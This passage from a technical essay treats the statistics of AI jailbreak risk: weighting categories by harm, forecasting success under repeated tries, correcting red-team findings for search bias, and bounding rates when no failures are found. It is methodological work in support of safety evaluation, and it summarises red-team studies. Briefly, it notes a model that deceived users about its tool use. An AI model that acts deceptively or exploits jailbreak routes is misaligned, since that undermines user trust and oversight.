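A threat model also gives the jailbreak share a usable meaning. Write g(c) for the fraction of attackers' goals that fall in category c and p(c) for the probability that an attack on such a goal succeeds under the stated conditions. The category's share of successful attacks is

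g(c) × p(c) / sum of g × p over all categories

This repeats the Bayes' rule calculation for the bank's contractors, but g(c) now depends on what attackers want instead of how contractors divided their week. If 90% of attackers' goals concern fraud and 10% concern weapons, and the success probabilities are 5% for fraud and 20% for weapons, fraud accounts for 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.020), or 69%, of the successes. If the goals were split evenly, fraud would account for 20%.

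Rewording an attack a thousand times no longer matters unless it makes attackers more likely to succeed. A universal jailbreak counts under whatever goal someone uses it for. Splitting a category still divides its share, so the categories have to stay fixed.

Defining the number this way still leaves its value unknown, because nobody can observe the full distribution of attackers' goals. But once the number is defined, people can use evidence to argue about its value. Two organisations that publish different distributions can see why their shares disagree, which they can't do if each has only counted "jailbreaks".

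### From successes to expected harm

A category's share of successes treats a rude joke and a working piece of malware as equals. Risk also depends on how much harm each success does and on how many hostile requests arrive, neither of which is part of the three-part definition. For a stated period of use,

category risk = hostile requests × success probability × harm per success

Suppose that in one year a model receives 1,000,000 hostile requests in category A and 1,000 in category B. Harm is measured in arbitrary units, which could represent money lost or people injured.

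| | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile requests | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Success probability | 0.1% | 2% |
| Expected successes | 1,000 | 20 |
| Harm per success | 1 | 200 |
| Expected harm | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Share of successes | 98% | 2% |
| Share of expected harm | 20% | 80% |

Category B accounts for 20 of the 1,020 successes and 4,000 of the 5,000 units of harm. A has 50 successes for every one in B, but each success in B does 200 times as much harm as one in A, so B does 200/50 = 4 times as much harm in total.

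A red team that made 1,000 attempts in each category would expect to find one jailbreak in A and 20 in B. If it reported them all, B would account for about 95% of the findings, compared with 2% of the successes in actual use and 80% of the harm. B's finding share is closer to its share of the harm than to its share of the successes here, but only by coincidence. If each success in B did 2 units of harm instead of 200, the red team would find the same jailbreaks, but B's share of the harm would be under 4%.

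The harm done by a success is the hardest quantity to estimate, and it can decide the ranking by itself. Categories A and B are equally risky if a success in B does 50 units of harm. If experts can narrow that figure only to between 20 and 2,000, B's share of the harm could be anywhere from 29% to 98%.

Harm has to be averaged over successes, not over requests. Suppose half of B's requests would do 400 units of harm but never succeed, and the other half succeed 4% of the time but do no harm. The average request succeeds 2% of the time and would do 200 units of harm, so multiplying these averages by the number of requests gives 4,000 units, but the actual harm is zero. This kind of error could easily happen if developers guard most carefully against the most harmful requests.

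The success probability and the harm per success must also use the same definition of success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that translate requests into languages with little training data. These succeeded in 96.0% of cases under a rule that counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, but in 2.7% when a language model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. For one target model, 31 of 50 final replies only translated the request back into English. Either definition can give the right risk if the harm per success is based on it too, but multiplying the 96.0% by the harm of a useful answer would greatly overstate the risk. Even a specific and convincing answer may do little harm. AISI notes that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the information could be wrong or too difficult for a novice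 to use.

Some harm would happen even without the model. Clymer and colleagues exclude it by defining a model's contribution as the risk with the model deployed minus the risk without it. If three quarters of B's harm and none of A's would have happened anyway, the model would add 1,000 units of harm in each category.

Their risk formula resembles the one above but counts projects instead of requests. A project is a novice's effort, lasting more than two weeks, to cause large-scale harm in some particular way. The risk is the expected number of projects per year, times the average probability that a project succeeds, times the expected damage of a success. The probability of success grows with the time a person invests, and safeguards reduce it by wasting some of that time. If somebody with an unrestricted model would have a 10% chance of success after 30 days, and evading the safeguards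 takes another 20 days, they reach 10% only after 50 days, and many people would have given up by then.

This version suits harms that need dozens of jailbroken answers. Counting requests is more natural when a single answer can do damage, as a fraudulent letter can. In either version, merging or splitting categories affects their risk. If someone divided B into ten equal subcategories, each would have 400 units of harm and A would rank first with 1,000, although the total would still be 5,000.

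### Persistent attackers

In the example, each request gets one try, but people who are refused can ask again. If a single try succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of n tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n, as with repeated conversations at DEF CON.

In the next table, every attacker makes the same number of tries, stops at the first success and does the same harm as before.

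| Tries per request | Success in A | Success in B | B's share of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% | 80% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 18.3% | 79% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 86.7% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | nearly 100% | 24% |

Repeated tries multiply the harm in both categories, but the requests that haven't yet succeeded run out in B while many remain in A. At 1,000 tries, A has overtaken B. Attackers may be more persistent in one category than in the other. If those in B make 100 tries and those in A give up after one, B accounts for 99% of the harm.

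The formula assumes that tries are independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal does better than it predicts, and an attacker does worse if the developer closes their account after the fifth try. *Cortex* avoids the assumption by treating an adaptive attack as one trial with its own fixed budget, but this requires testers to repeat the whole attack many times.

The success probability p also varies between requests, so the correct method is to calculate 1 − (1 − p)^n for each request, where n is the number of tries, and average the results. Using the average p instead always gives a higher figure for more than one try, unless all requests have the same p. Suppose half of the requests in a category succeed on 2% of tries and the rest never do. Within 100 tries, 87% of the first half will succeed and none of the rest, so the correct figure for the category is 43%. The average p is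 1%, which would give 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a forecasting method. They assume that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Averaging over that distribution, the fraction of requests that still haven't succeeded after N tries is approximately a constant times N^(−α) when N is large. If every request had the same p, that fraction would shrink exponentially. Under the beta distribution it shrinks much more slowly, because the requests that remain are increasingly the difficult ones. A tester who knows the success rate after n tries can therefore predict it for N tries:

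success after N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − success after n tries) × (n/N)^α

For instance, if 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 tries and α is 0.4, the 40% that remain shrink by a factor of 0.1^0.4, or about 0.4, by the thousandth try. That leaves 16%, so the forecast is 84%. A smaller α means slower progress for the attacker. (One passage in the paper says the reverse, which contradicts its own formula.)

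Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests with three attack methods, two target models and two judges, for twelve combinations in all. They used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. Their forecasts missed by 1.66 percentage points on average and by about six at worst. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N, missed by 12.04 points on average. It does worse because it predicts that a request with no successes in 100 tries will never succeed. In one combination, the true success rate was 88.0%, and the simpler method predicted 65.4% while the new method predicted 88.9%.

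The ranking of attacks also changed with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method had a lower success rate than another on the first try, overtook it by the fifteenth and led by 92.6% to 75.2% after 1,000. Harm categories could also change rank if their success probabilities are spread differently. Feng and colleagues pooled all 159 requests, so checking this would require fitting α separately for each category, using fewer requests for each fit. They also caution that α and β describe one set of requests with one attack, model and judge, and may change if any of these changes.

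### From a small test to a large deployment

Real use involves more tries at the same requests than a test does. It also brings many more different requests, some far more dangerous than any the testers wrote. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the effect of these additional requests from a small sample.

A query's elicitation probability is the chance that one reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and each gets one reply, the aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad reply, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). One can also forecast the worst-query risk, which is the largest of these probabilities.

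A test with 1,000 queries shows how high the top 1% and the top 0.1% of probabilities are. A deployment with 100,000 queries also depends on the top 0.001%, which the test is too small to contain. Extreme value theory suggests that the highest probabilities p, transformed to −log(−log p), should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

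In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts made from 100 to 1,000 queries were then compared with the results from larger sets. For worst-query risk in sets of up to 90,000 queries, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the transformed values. For aggregate risk in up to 500,000 queries, forecasts from 1,000 queries were typically off by a factor of about 20, compared with roughly 300 for the simpler method. (These factors are converted from the paper's average errors, which are on a logarithmic scale.) The worst-query forecasts were too low, and therefore falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

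An estimate that is off by a factor of 20 is still useful if the alternative is to assume that a behaviour absent from the test will never occur, but it is far too imprecise for ranking two categories whose risks differ by a factor of four. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt to the model. A red team violates the first assumption on purpose, since it looks for the queries most likely to work.

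Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful text, because sampling enough replies to estimate the probability of any harmful answer took too much computation. Angell and colleagues reduced the computation by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weighting each reply to reflect how likely the real model was to produce it. This let them estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. But they divided the rewordings at random, so many requests probably had versions in both groups, which made the task easier than forecasting for new requests.

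OpenAI has since taken a more direct approach. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then checked the replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving users about tool use. After the new model's release, the researchers measured the same categories in its real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

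Across 60 pairs of category and release, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Where a category's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test uses real prompts selected because they had caused misbehaviour before, and it covers only categories of forbidden content. In those categories, it predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, close to chance, compared with 92% for the simulation. Like a red team's findings, those prompts are useful for exposing failures, but they poorly predicted whether failures in a category would become more or less common.

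The simulation underestimated one kind of misbehaviour, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. For GPT-5.4, the newest model, its predictions were also no more accurate than assuming that every category would keep its previous rate, partly because many of the rates had hardly changed. A catastrophe that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million, which is an example of the wider problem of how to interpret finding no cases.

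A rate per 100,000 conversations reflects both how often people ask for something and how often the model complies, which are two inputs of the risk formula. A developer can multiply the rate by the number of conversations to estimate successes, without estimating hostile requests separately. The risk formula also requires the harm per success, which the rate doesn't include.

### Which inputs are public

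Outsiders know most about success probabilities. Anyone with access to a model can send it requests and count the harmful replies, although Angell and colleagues' efficient method for rare replies requires access to the model's weights. FAR.AI publishes estimates of what it would cost to find a universal jailbreak of each model it tests, which give some indication of how many tries an attacker could afford. The estimates assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own tools. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks found about tenfold.

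The number of hostile requests in each category is much harder for outsiders to learn. Williams and colleagues say that the best evidence about behaviour in real use comes from private conversation records, which only AI developers have. As a public substitute, they tested WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent records. That is encouraging for ordinary misbehaviour, but people who plan serious crimes are unlikely to volunteer their chats for research. OpenAI's sample is also incomplete, since it left out business customers, temporary chats and developers who use its API. Even complete records would not show what people intended to do with the answers.

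Logs don't show the harm per success. In the calculation by Clymer and colleagues, experts estimate the damage per successful project, the number of projects per year, the time people would invest and the probability of success without AI. Tests provide the other two inputs, which are how much an unrestricted model would help and how long it takes to evade the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues describe the calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

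Comparing two categories requires only the ratios of their requests, success probabilities and harms, which may be easier to estimate than the amounts themselves. But errors in the ratios multiply. In the example, B has four times the expected harm of A. If each of the three ratios could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, B's expected harm could be anywhere from 0.15 to 108 times A's, and its share of their combined expected harm could be from 13% to 99%.

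## Correcting category shares for the search

A search that finds 5% of a model's fraud jailbreaks and 60% of its weapons jailbreaks produces misleading category shares, but anyone who knows both percentages can correct the shares. Survey statisticians have had a method for this since 1952. But red teams rarely know their detection probabilities, and the figures they do have, such as the number of attempts, correct for something other than detection probability.

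### Dividing each finding by its detection probability

Surveys often sample some groups more heavily than others. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, proposed a way to estimate a total for the whole population from such a sample. A household that had a 1 in 20 chance of being in the survey counts as 20 households, and one that had a 1 in 2 chance counts as two. Statisticians call this chance the inclusion probability, written π. The estimate is

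estimated total = sum of y/π over everything in the sample

where y is the quantity to add up. To count jailbreaks, we set y to 1 for each finding and use its detection probability as π.

In the invented example with a complete list of jailbreaks, the red team had 40 fraud findings and 120 weapons findings:

- fraud: 40 / 0.05 = 800
- weapons: 120 / 0.60 = 200

The weapons share falls from 75% of the findings to 200 out of 1,000, or 20%, which is the true jailbreak share.

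This works because each jailbreak adds 1 to the estimate on average. For example, if the search has a 0.05 probability of finding a particular fraud jailbreak, that jailbreak adds 1/0.05 = 20 when found and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.05 × 20 = 1. The average estimate over many repeated searches therefore equals the number of jailbreaks that exist, provided the search has some chance of finding each one. Jailbreaks the search could never find add nothing, and a category with no findings gets an estimate of zero even if it contains jailbreaks.

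A single search can still miss the true number through luck. If it had found 33 fraud jailbreaks instead of 40, the estimate would have been 660. *Unequal probability sampling*, a chapter of an online statistics text, gives the variance of the estimate as a sum over all pairs i and j in the population:

variance = sum of (πᵢⱼ − πᵢπⱼ) × (yᵢ/πᵢ) × (yⱼ/πⱼ)

Here πᵢⱼ is the probability that the sample includes both i and j. If the search finds each jailbreak independently of the others, πᵢⱼ equals πᵢπⱼ for any two different jailbreaks, and those terms vanish. Only the terms that pair a jailbreak with itself remain, and each of them equals (1 − π)/π when y is 1:

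- fraud: 800 × 0.95/0.05 = 15,200, with a square root of 123
- weapons: 200 × 0.40/0.60 = 133, with a square root of 12

The estimates are therefore about 800 ± 123 fraud jailbreaks and 200 ± 12 weapons jailbreaks (± one standard error). Fraud has the larger margin because each fraud finding stands for 20 jailbreaks. The corrected weapons share is 20%, with a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points.

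The independence assumption is optimistic, since a tester who finds one working jailbreak will often find close variants of it too. If the 800 fraud jailbreaks formed 80 groups of ten, and the search found either all or none of each group, the standard error for fraud would rise from 123 to 390.

Reweighting doesn't require equal effort in every category. According to the chapter, unequal probabilities can even give more precise estimates than equal ones, especially when they are roughly proportional to y. If y is the harm a jailbreak could do, a red team that looks hardest for the most harmful jailbreaks is well placed to estimate total harm, as long as it knows its detection probabilities. The same search may give a poor estimate of the number of jailbreaks, because the best probabilities for estimating one quantity can be far from the best for another.

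### When the detection probabilities are wrong

The standard errors above don't include any uncertainty in the detection probabilities of 5% and 60%. The next table keeps the probability for weapons at 60% and varies the one for fraud.

| Fraud detection probability | Estimated fraud jailbreaks | Weapons share |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1,600 | 11% |
| 5% | 800 | 20% |
| 10% | 400 | 33% |

A twofold error moves the weapons share by 9 or 13 points, several times its standard error. A larger search would reduce the standard error but would not correct this mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues draw the same distinction for success rates. They treat sampling variation as a matter of reliability and systematic mismeasurement as a matter of validity, and confidence intervals and significance tests address only the first.

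Only the ratio between the detection probabilities affects the shares, as the odds form showed. If the true values were 2.5% and 30%, the estimates would double to 1,600 and 400, but weapons would still make up 20%.

Detection probabilities can also vary within a category. Suppose 400 of the fraud jailbreaks have a 9% chance of detection and the other 400 have a 1% chance. The average is still 5%, and the search would still find 40 on average, 36 of them easy to detect and 4 hard. Weighting each finding by the inverse of its own detection probability gives 36/0.09 + 4/0.01 = 800. But a red team that averaged the detection probabilities of the jailbreaks it had found would get 8.2%, because most of those are easy, and it would estimate only about 490. The separate weights give the right answer on average, but each hard finding adds 100 jailbreaks to the estimate, so the standard error rises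 from 123 to about 210.

### Dividing by effort instead

Red teams are more likely to know how many attempts they made than what fraction of the existing jailbreaks they found. Dividing findings by attempts gives success rates of 10% for fraud and 1% for weapons. Converting these rates into shares would give weapons 1/11, or 9%, which is too low, just as 75% was too high. The 9% is the share of findings that weapons would have if the red team had made the same number of attempts in each category at the same success rates, not the share of all jailbreaks that concern weapons.

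Suppose testers pick their attempts at random, without repeats, from a list of possible inputs for each category. The fraud list has 8,000 inputs, including the 800 jailbreaks, and the weapons list has 20,000, including the 200 jailbreaks. The 400 fraud attempts cover 5% of their list and the 12,000 weapons attempts cover 60% of theirs, so these are the detection probabilities. The lists also give the correct success rates, 800/8,000 = 10% for fraud and 200/20,000 = 1% for weapons.

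An effort log records the numbers of attempts (400 and 12,000) but not the sizes of the input lists (8,000 and 20,000). If the fraud list had 80,000 inputs and 8,000 jailbreaks, the red team would still expect 40 successes in 400 attempts. The detection probability would be 0.5% instead of 5%, but no one could tell from the log.

Real inputs don't come from a list of known length, and testers don't pick them at random. Logging the hours, the tester and the model's replies makes the success rate more informative, but it doesn't show how many possible inputs there are. In the two runs by Broadwater and Broadwater, for example, the number of prompts known to fail doubled while the rate of unsafe replies hardly changed.

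### Reconstructing effort from usage logs

Effort can be hard to measure. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty programme in which Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a model guarded by extra filters. The company invited 405 people and estimates that 183 took an active part. Nobody had recorded how long they worked, so the researchers estimated it from the timestamps of their queries.

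The researchers divided time into equal intervals and counted a tester as working throughout any interval that contained at least one query. With half-hour intervals, for example, someone who sent queries at 10:05, 10:10 and 11:50 would get credit for two intervals, or one hour. The total depends on the interval length, so they surveyed 69 testers about their hours and chose the length that best reproduced the answers.

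The resulting estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. To check the method, the researchers repeatedly fitted it to 45 of the surveyed testers and predicted the total for the other 24. The usual intervals were much too narrow, and the researchers had to use what would normally be a 99.9% interval to contain the true total 90% of the time. The estimate may be too high, because people may overstate their hours. The paper's headline figure of over 3,000 hours is close to the bottom of the interval.

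The hours cover the whole programme and aren't divided among the ten questions that testers tried to get answered. If an answer counts when it has at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give, four reports contain an answer to the hardest question and more than 30 contain an answer to the easiest. If testers soon gave up on the hardest question, part of this gap reflects effort. Checking this would require a record of the time spent on each question, which is hard to keep because a tester may work on several questions in the same half hour.

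### The policing correction

Organisers may use the findings from one exercise to decide where to look in the next. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied the same practice in policing. Software such as PredPol uses records of past incidents to predict where crime will occur. Police patrol the areas with the most predicted crime, and the crimes they discover there go into the records used for the next prediction.

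Ensign and colleagues modelled this with an urn of red and black balls. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols region A if it was red or region B if it was black. If the officer discovers a crime, the officer adds another ball of the same colour to the urn. Suppose a patrol discovers a crime on 10% of days in A and 11% in B. In the long run, the fraction of black balls approaches 100%, and B gets almost all the patrols. If the two rates are equal, the long-run split is random and depends on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start.

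The correction is to discard some of the discovered incidents, and more of them where police patrol more often. If police spend 90% of their days in A, they drop 90% of the incidents discovered there and 10% of those discovered in B. Over 1,000 days, the expected numbers would be:

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol days | 900 | 100 |
| Discovery rate per day | 10% | 11% |
| Incidents discovered | 90 | 11 |
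| Fraction kept | 10% | 90% |
| Incidents kept | 9 | 9.9 |

Region A has 89% of the discovered incidents but 48% of those kept, which matches the 10-to-11 ratio of the crime rates. Ensign and colleagues describe the method as a variant of the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. Weighting the incidents gives the same ratio, 100 (90/0.9) to 110 (11/0.1), without discarding any.

They tested the correction on data from the two regions of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents. Based on estimated drug use, 56.7% of the patrols should have gone to the first region. The uncorrected urn model sent all of them there, while the corrected one settled near 56.7%. Filtering the incidents before they reached PredPol also brought its predictions close to the right split, though they remained noisy. Including crimes that residents had reported reduced the runaway effect but didn't remove it.

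A red team could weight its findings by the inverse of each category's share of attempts, which would stop an early lead from attracting ever more effort. But patrol days measure effort, so the policing correction produces a rate per unit of effort. This matches the true crime rate only under the model's assumption that a patrol discovers crime at the region's true rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that crime records are uneven across areas and types of crime, and that the correction might then fail. The corresponding assumption for a red team is that equal effort uncovers an equal fraction of the jailbreaks in each category. The lists above violate this assumption, because 400 attempts uncover 5% of the fraud jailbreaks but only 2% of the weapons ones.

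### Testers who follow success

Success rates themselves can be biased if testers decide what to do next based on what has worked. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, examine this for a standard problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown average payouts. Each harm category can be treated as a machine, with a payout of 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failure. Returning more often to machines that have paid out makes their observed averages too low. Stopping when the results look good makes the averages too high, as does picking the best-looking machine afterwards.

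A small example shows how the first result happens. Each of 1,000 testers makes one attempt in a category with a true success rate of 10%, and makes a second attempt only if the first one worked. On average, 900 testers fail and record a rate of 0%. Of the 100 who try again, 10 succeed and record 100%, while 90 fail and record 50%. The average recorded rate is (10 × 100% + 90 × 50%) / 1,000 = 5.5%. This is below 10% because testers who fail first stop with a rate of 0%, while most of those who succeed first fail on their second attempt, which lowers their rate.

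Pooling the results avoids the problem here. The testers succeed in 110 of 1,100 attempts, which is exactly 10%. Shin and colleagues prove that the expected number of successes equals the true rate times the expected number of attempts, even when earlier results determine who continues and when they stop. Red teams should therefore add up successes and attempts over many testers before dividing, instead of averaging the testers' rates. The proof assumes that the true rate stays fixed, so it doesn't cover testers who improve as they go.

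Pooling doesn't correct the error that comes from highlighting the category with the highest observed rate. If five categories all have a true success rate of 10% and each receives 100 attempts, the highest observed rate will be about 13.5% on average. A report that highlights that category will usually overstate its rate. More data reduces the error, and *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019) gives conditions under which observed averages approach the true ones even when choices depend on the data.

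### Testers who stop at the first success

A bounty hunter has little reason to continue after finding a jailbreak that earns the reward. If the first success comes on attempt T, the tester's observed success rate is 1/T. For a true rate p, Shin and colleagues give the average of 1/T as

p × log(1/p) / (1 − p)

using the natural logarithm. With p = 0.1, the average is about 0.256, more than two and a half times the true rate. One tester in ten succeeds immediately and records 100%, and another 9% succeed on the second attempt and record 50%. These two groups alone bring the average to 14.5%.

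The exaggeration is greater for rarer successes. With p = 0.01, the average estimate is 0.047, nearly five times too high. Two categories with true rates of 10% and 1% would appear to differ by a factor of 5.5 instead of 10.

In *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling* (Haldane, 1945), the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane considered how many blood cells to count when estimating the frequency of one type. Counting 1,000 cells might give 20 ± 1.3% for a common type, which is more precise than many purposes require, or 1 ± 0.31% for a rare one, which can't be clearly distinguished from 2%. Stopping after a fixed number of successes, here cells of the type being estimated, makes the relative precision similar in both cases.

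Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, also showed how to remove the bias. If the r-th success comes on attempt N, the unbiased estimate is

(r − 1) / (N − 1)

The tester always stops on a success, so the formula leaves the last attempt out of both counts. If the tenth success comes on attempt 91, the estimate is 9/90 = 10%, instead of 10/91 = 11%. Haldane's approximate variance, r(N − r)/(N²(N − 1)), gives a standard error of 3.3 percentage points. *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (Mendo, 2024) gives the identity behind the correction. The average of 1/(N − 1) equals p/(r − 1), so multiplying by r − 1 gives p.

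The correction doesn't help one tester who stops at the first success, because r − 1 is then zero. *Estimation of a probability in inverse binomial sampling* (2010) therefore states its result for r ≥ 2. But if 100 testers with the same success rate each stop at their first success and make 1,000 attempts in total, we can treat them as one search that stopped at its hundredth success. The estimate is then 99/999, or 9.9%.

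An organiser could deliberately continue the search in each category until it reaches 27 successes. According to a bound that Mendo cites, the estimated success rate would then have a standard error below one fifth of the true rate, however low that rate is. The search would take an average of 270 attempts in a category with a 10% success rate and 2,700 in one with a 1% rate. If each success became a finding, the two categories would have equal shares of the findings, even though the red team had measured a tenfold difference in their success rates.

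### Importance sampling

Reweighting can also turn results from a deliberately unrepresentative test into an estimate for ordinary use. Suppose 99% of real requests fall in category A and 1% in category B, and that 0.1% of requests in A and 10% of those in B get a harmful reply. A tester who sends 1,000 requests from each category would expect one harmful reply in A and 100 in B, so about 99% of the findings would be in B.

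Half of the test requests came from A, compared with 99% of real ones, so each result in A gets a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. Each result in B gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The weighted totals of harmful replies are 1.98 for A and 2 for B, so B accounts for about half of the harmful replies in real use. Dividing the sum, 3.98, by the 2,000 test requests gives an overall harmful reply rate of 0.199%.

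This is importance sampling. In general, if P is the distribution of interest and Q is the one that produced the sample, each result gets the weight

P(x) / Q(x)

The tester must know both probabilities, at least for the cases in the sample. Every failure that can occur under P must also have a positive probability under Q, which is called the support condition. If the tester had sent no requests from A, no weight could have recovered A's half of the harmful replies.

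Angell and colleagues use such weights when they sample replies from their unsafe version of a model. A harmful reply with a probability of one in a million from the real model and one in a thousand from the unsafe version counts as a thousandth of a harmful reply. To meet the support condition, they can mix some of the real model's probabilities into the unsafe version, so that it can produce anything the real model can. They matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

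Angell and colleagues' method corrects for how they sampled the replies, but their requests came from fixed lists. It can therefore show that one request is more likely than another to get a harmful reply, but not how often people send either. As a next step, they suggest modelling the prompts that users write.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reweights the inputs instead. Five nines means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would need about ten million runs to measure a failure rate that low with a standard error of one in a million. Kim and colleagues used a program that varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems, producing about 100,000 versions of each. Every version was equally likely under P, so they knew P exactly.

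The failures were heavily concentrated. On one problem, about 82% of one model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. The researchers ran a batch of versions, shifted Q towards those that had produced failures, and repeated this ten times. In the best case, they needed 156 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling for an equally narrow confidence interval. In other cases they needed almost as many runs as ordinary sampling, since shifting Q helps little when failures are spread evenly.

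A search that concentrates on known failures could miss others, so Kim and colleagues drew 10%, 30% or 50% of the final sample from the original distribution P. With a 10% share, every version keeps at least a tenth of its original probability, and no weight can exceed 10. This protection can reduce the savings, and in the best case the gain fell from 156 times with a 10% share to 85 times with 30% and 83 times with 50%.

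### Why human testers can't supply the weights

Angell and colleagues can compute their weights because a language model assigns a probability to every reply it could write. There is no such number for the prompts a contractor writes to attack a bank's assistant. Those prompts depend on the contractor's experience, what they have just tried and what colleagues have mentioned. Asking the contractor afterwards wouldn't help much, because few people could say whether they had a 1% or a 0.01% chance of thinking of a particular prompt.

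Category shares are easier to correct when the search is automated, but only if the search keeps the necessary records. The model that writes the attempts assigns each one a probability given its instructions. If a program keeps and rewrites the best prompts over hundreds of rounds, however, the chance of finding a given jailbreak also depends on every prompt the program kept or discarded.

P is often missing as well. Chouldechova and colleagues note that probabilistic threat models have been central to influential work on machine learning security but remain largely absent from AI red teaming. Without such a model, a red team has no target distribution for reweighting its findings, even if it knows exactly how it searched.

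### Giving part of the effort to a lottery

Organisers can create some of the missing probabilities by assigning part of the work at random. Weidinger and colleagues did something similar when they gave testers randomly generated instructions. Random assignment requires a list to draw from. No list of a model's jailbreaks exists, but an organiser can list forbidden requests.

Suppose the list has 1,000 fraud requests and 1,000 weapons requests. The organiser draws 100 of each by lottery and has testers make ten attempts at every request drawn. If they succeed at least once on 30 of the fraud requests and 6 of the weapons requests, the inclusion probability of 0.1 gives these estimates:

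- fraud: 30 / 0.1 = 300 requests, with a standard error of 44
- weapons: 6 / 0.1 = 60 requests, with a standard error of 23

Weapons would account for 60 of 360 vulnerable requests, or 17%, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. A request counts as vulnerable if these testers can get it answered within ten attempts. This definition includes the testers' skill, so the organiser doesn't need to know the probability that a tester finds any particular jailbreak. The estimate still depends on who wrote the list and would change with better testers or more attempts.

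Testers can spend the rest of their time as they like. The jailbreaks they find then still need fixing, but they don't enter the estimate unless the organiser knows how likely each request was to be tested. The organiser can give some requests better odds than others in the lottery, and can change the odds as results come in, provided every request keeps a positive chance and the organiser records the odds at each draw.

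A random draw finds fewer failures than a targeted search. Broadwater and Broadwater had 4,923 prompts that produced no unsafe reply in five tries, and 790 of them (16%) failed in a longer test. A program trained on the short test ranked the prompts by how likely they seemed to fail, and 201 of the top 493 (41%) failed in the longer test. Anyone who tested only those 493 and applied their failure rate to the whole set would expect about 2,000 failing prompts instead of 790. Reweighting couldn't correct this, because the other prompts had no chance of selection.

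If the testers filled 99 of the 493 places with prompts drawn at random from the whole set and the rest with the top-ranked prompts, they would find roughly 175 failing prompts instead of 201. But they could use the 99 random prompts to estimate the total number of failing prompts in the set. This estimate would be right on average, with a standard error of about 180.

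## Estimating what the search did not find

If a red team reports no malicious-code jailbreaks, reweighting leaves the estimate for that category at zero, whether the search could be expected to find half of such jailbreaks or one in a thousand.

A known detection probability limits how many jailbreaks the search could have missed. If the search finds each jailbreak independently with probability d, it misses all M of them with probability (1 − d)^M. With d at 5%, the search would miss every jailbreak about 5.1% of the time if there were 58, and about 4.8% of the time if there were 59. So if it finds none, we can conclude with 95% confidence that there are at most 58. With d at 60%, the same result would mean there are at most 3.

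### The rule of three

Red teams seldom know the detection probability, but they can count attempts. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest success rate that is still compatible with n failures, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) takes as its main example AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If a model answers none of them harmfully, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or one in 174, on its rate of harmful replies, and the rule of three gives 0.58%. The approximation is less accurate for small tests. For ten requests with no harmful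 replies, it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

This is a bound on a success rate, not on the category's share of jailbreaks, and it assumes the attempts are independent. If the 520 prompts were 52 requests in ten wordings each, and all ten wordings of a request always succeeded or failed together, the test would have only 52 trials and the bound would be 5.6%.

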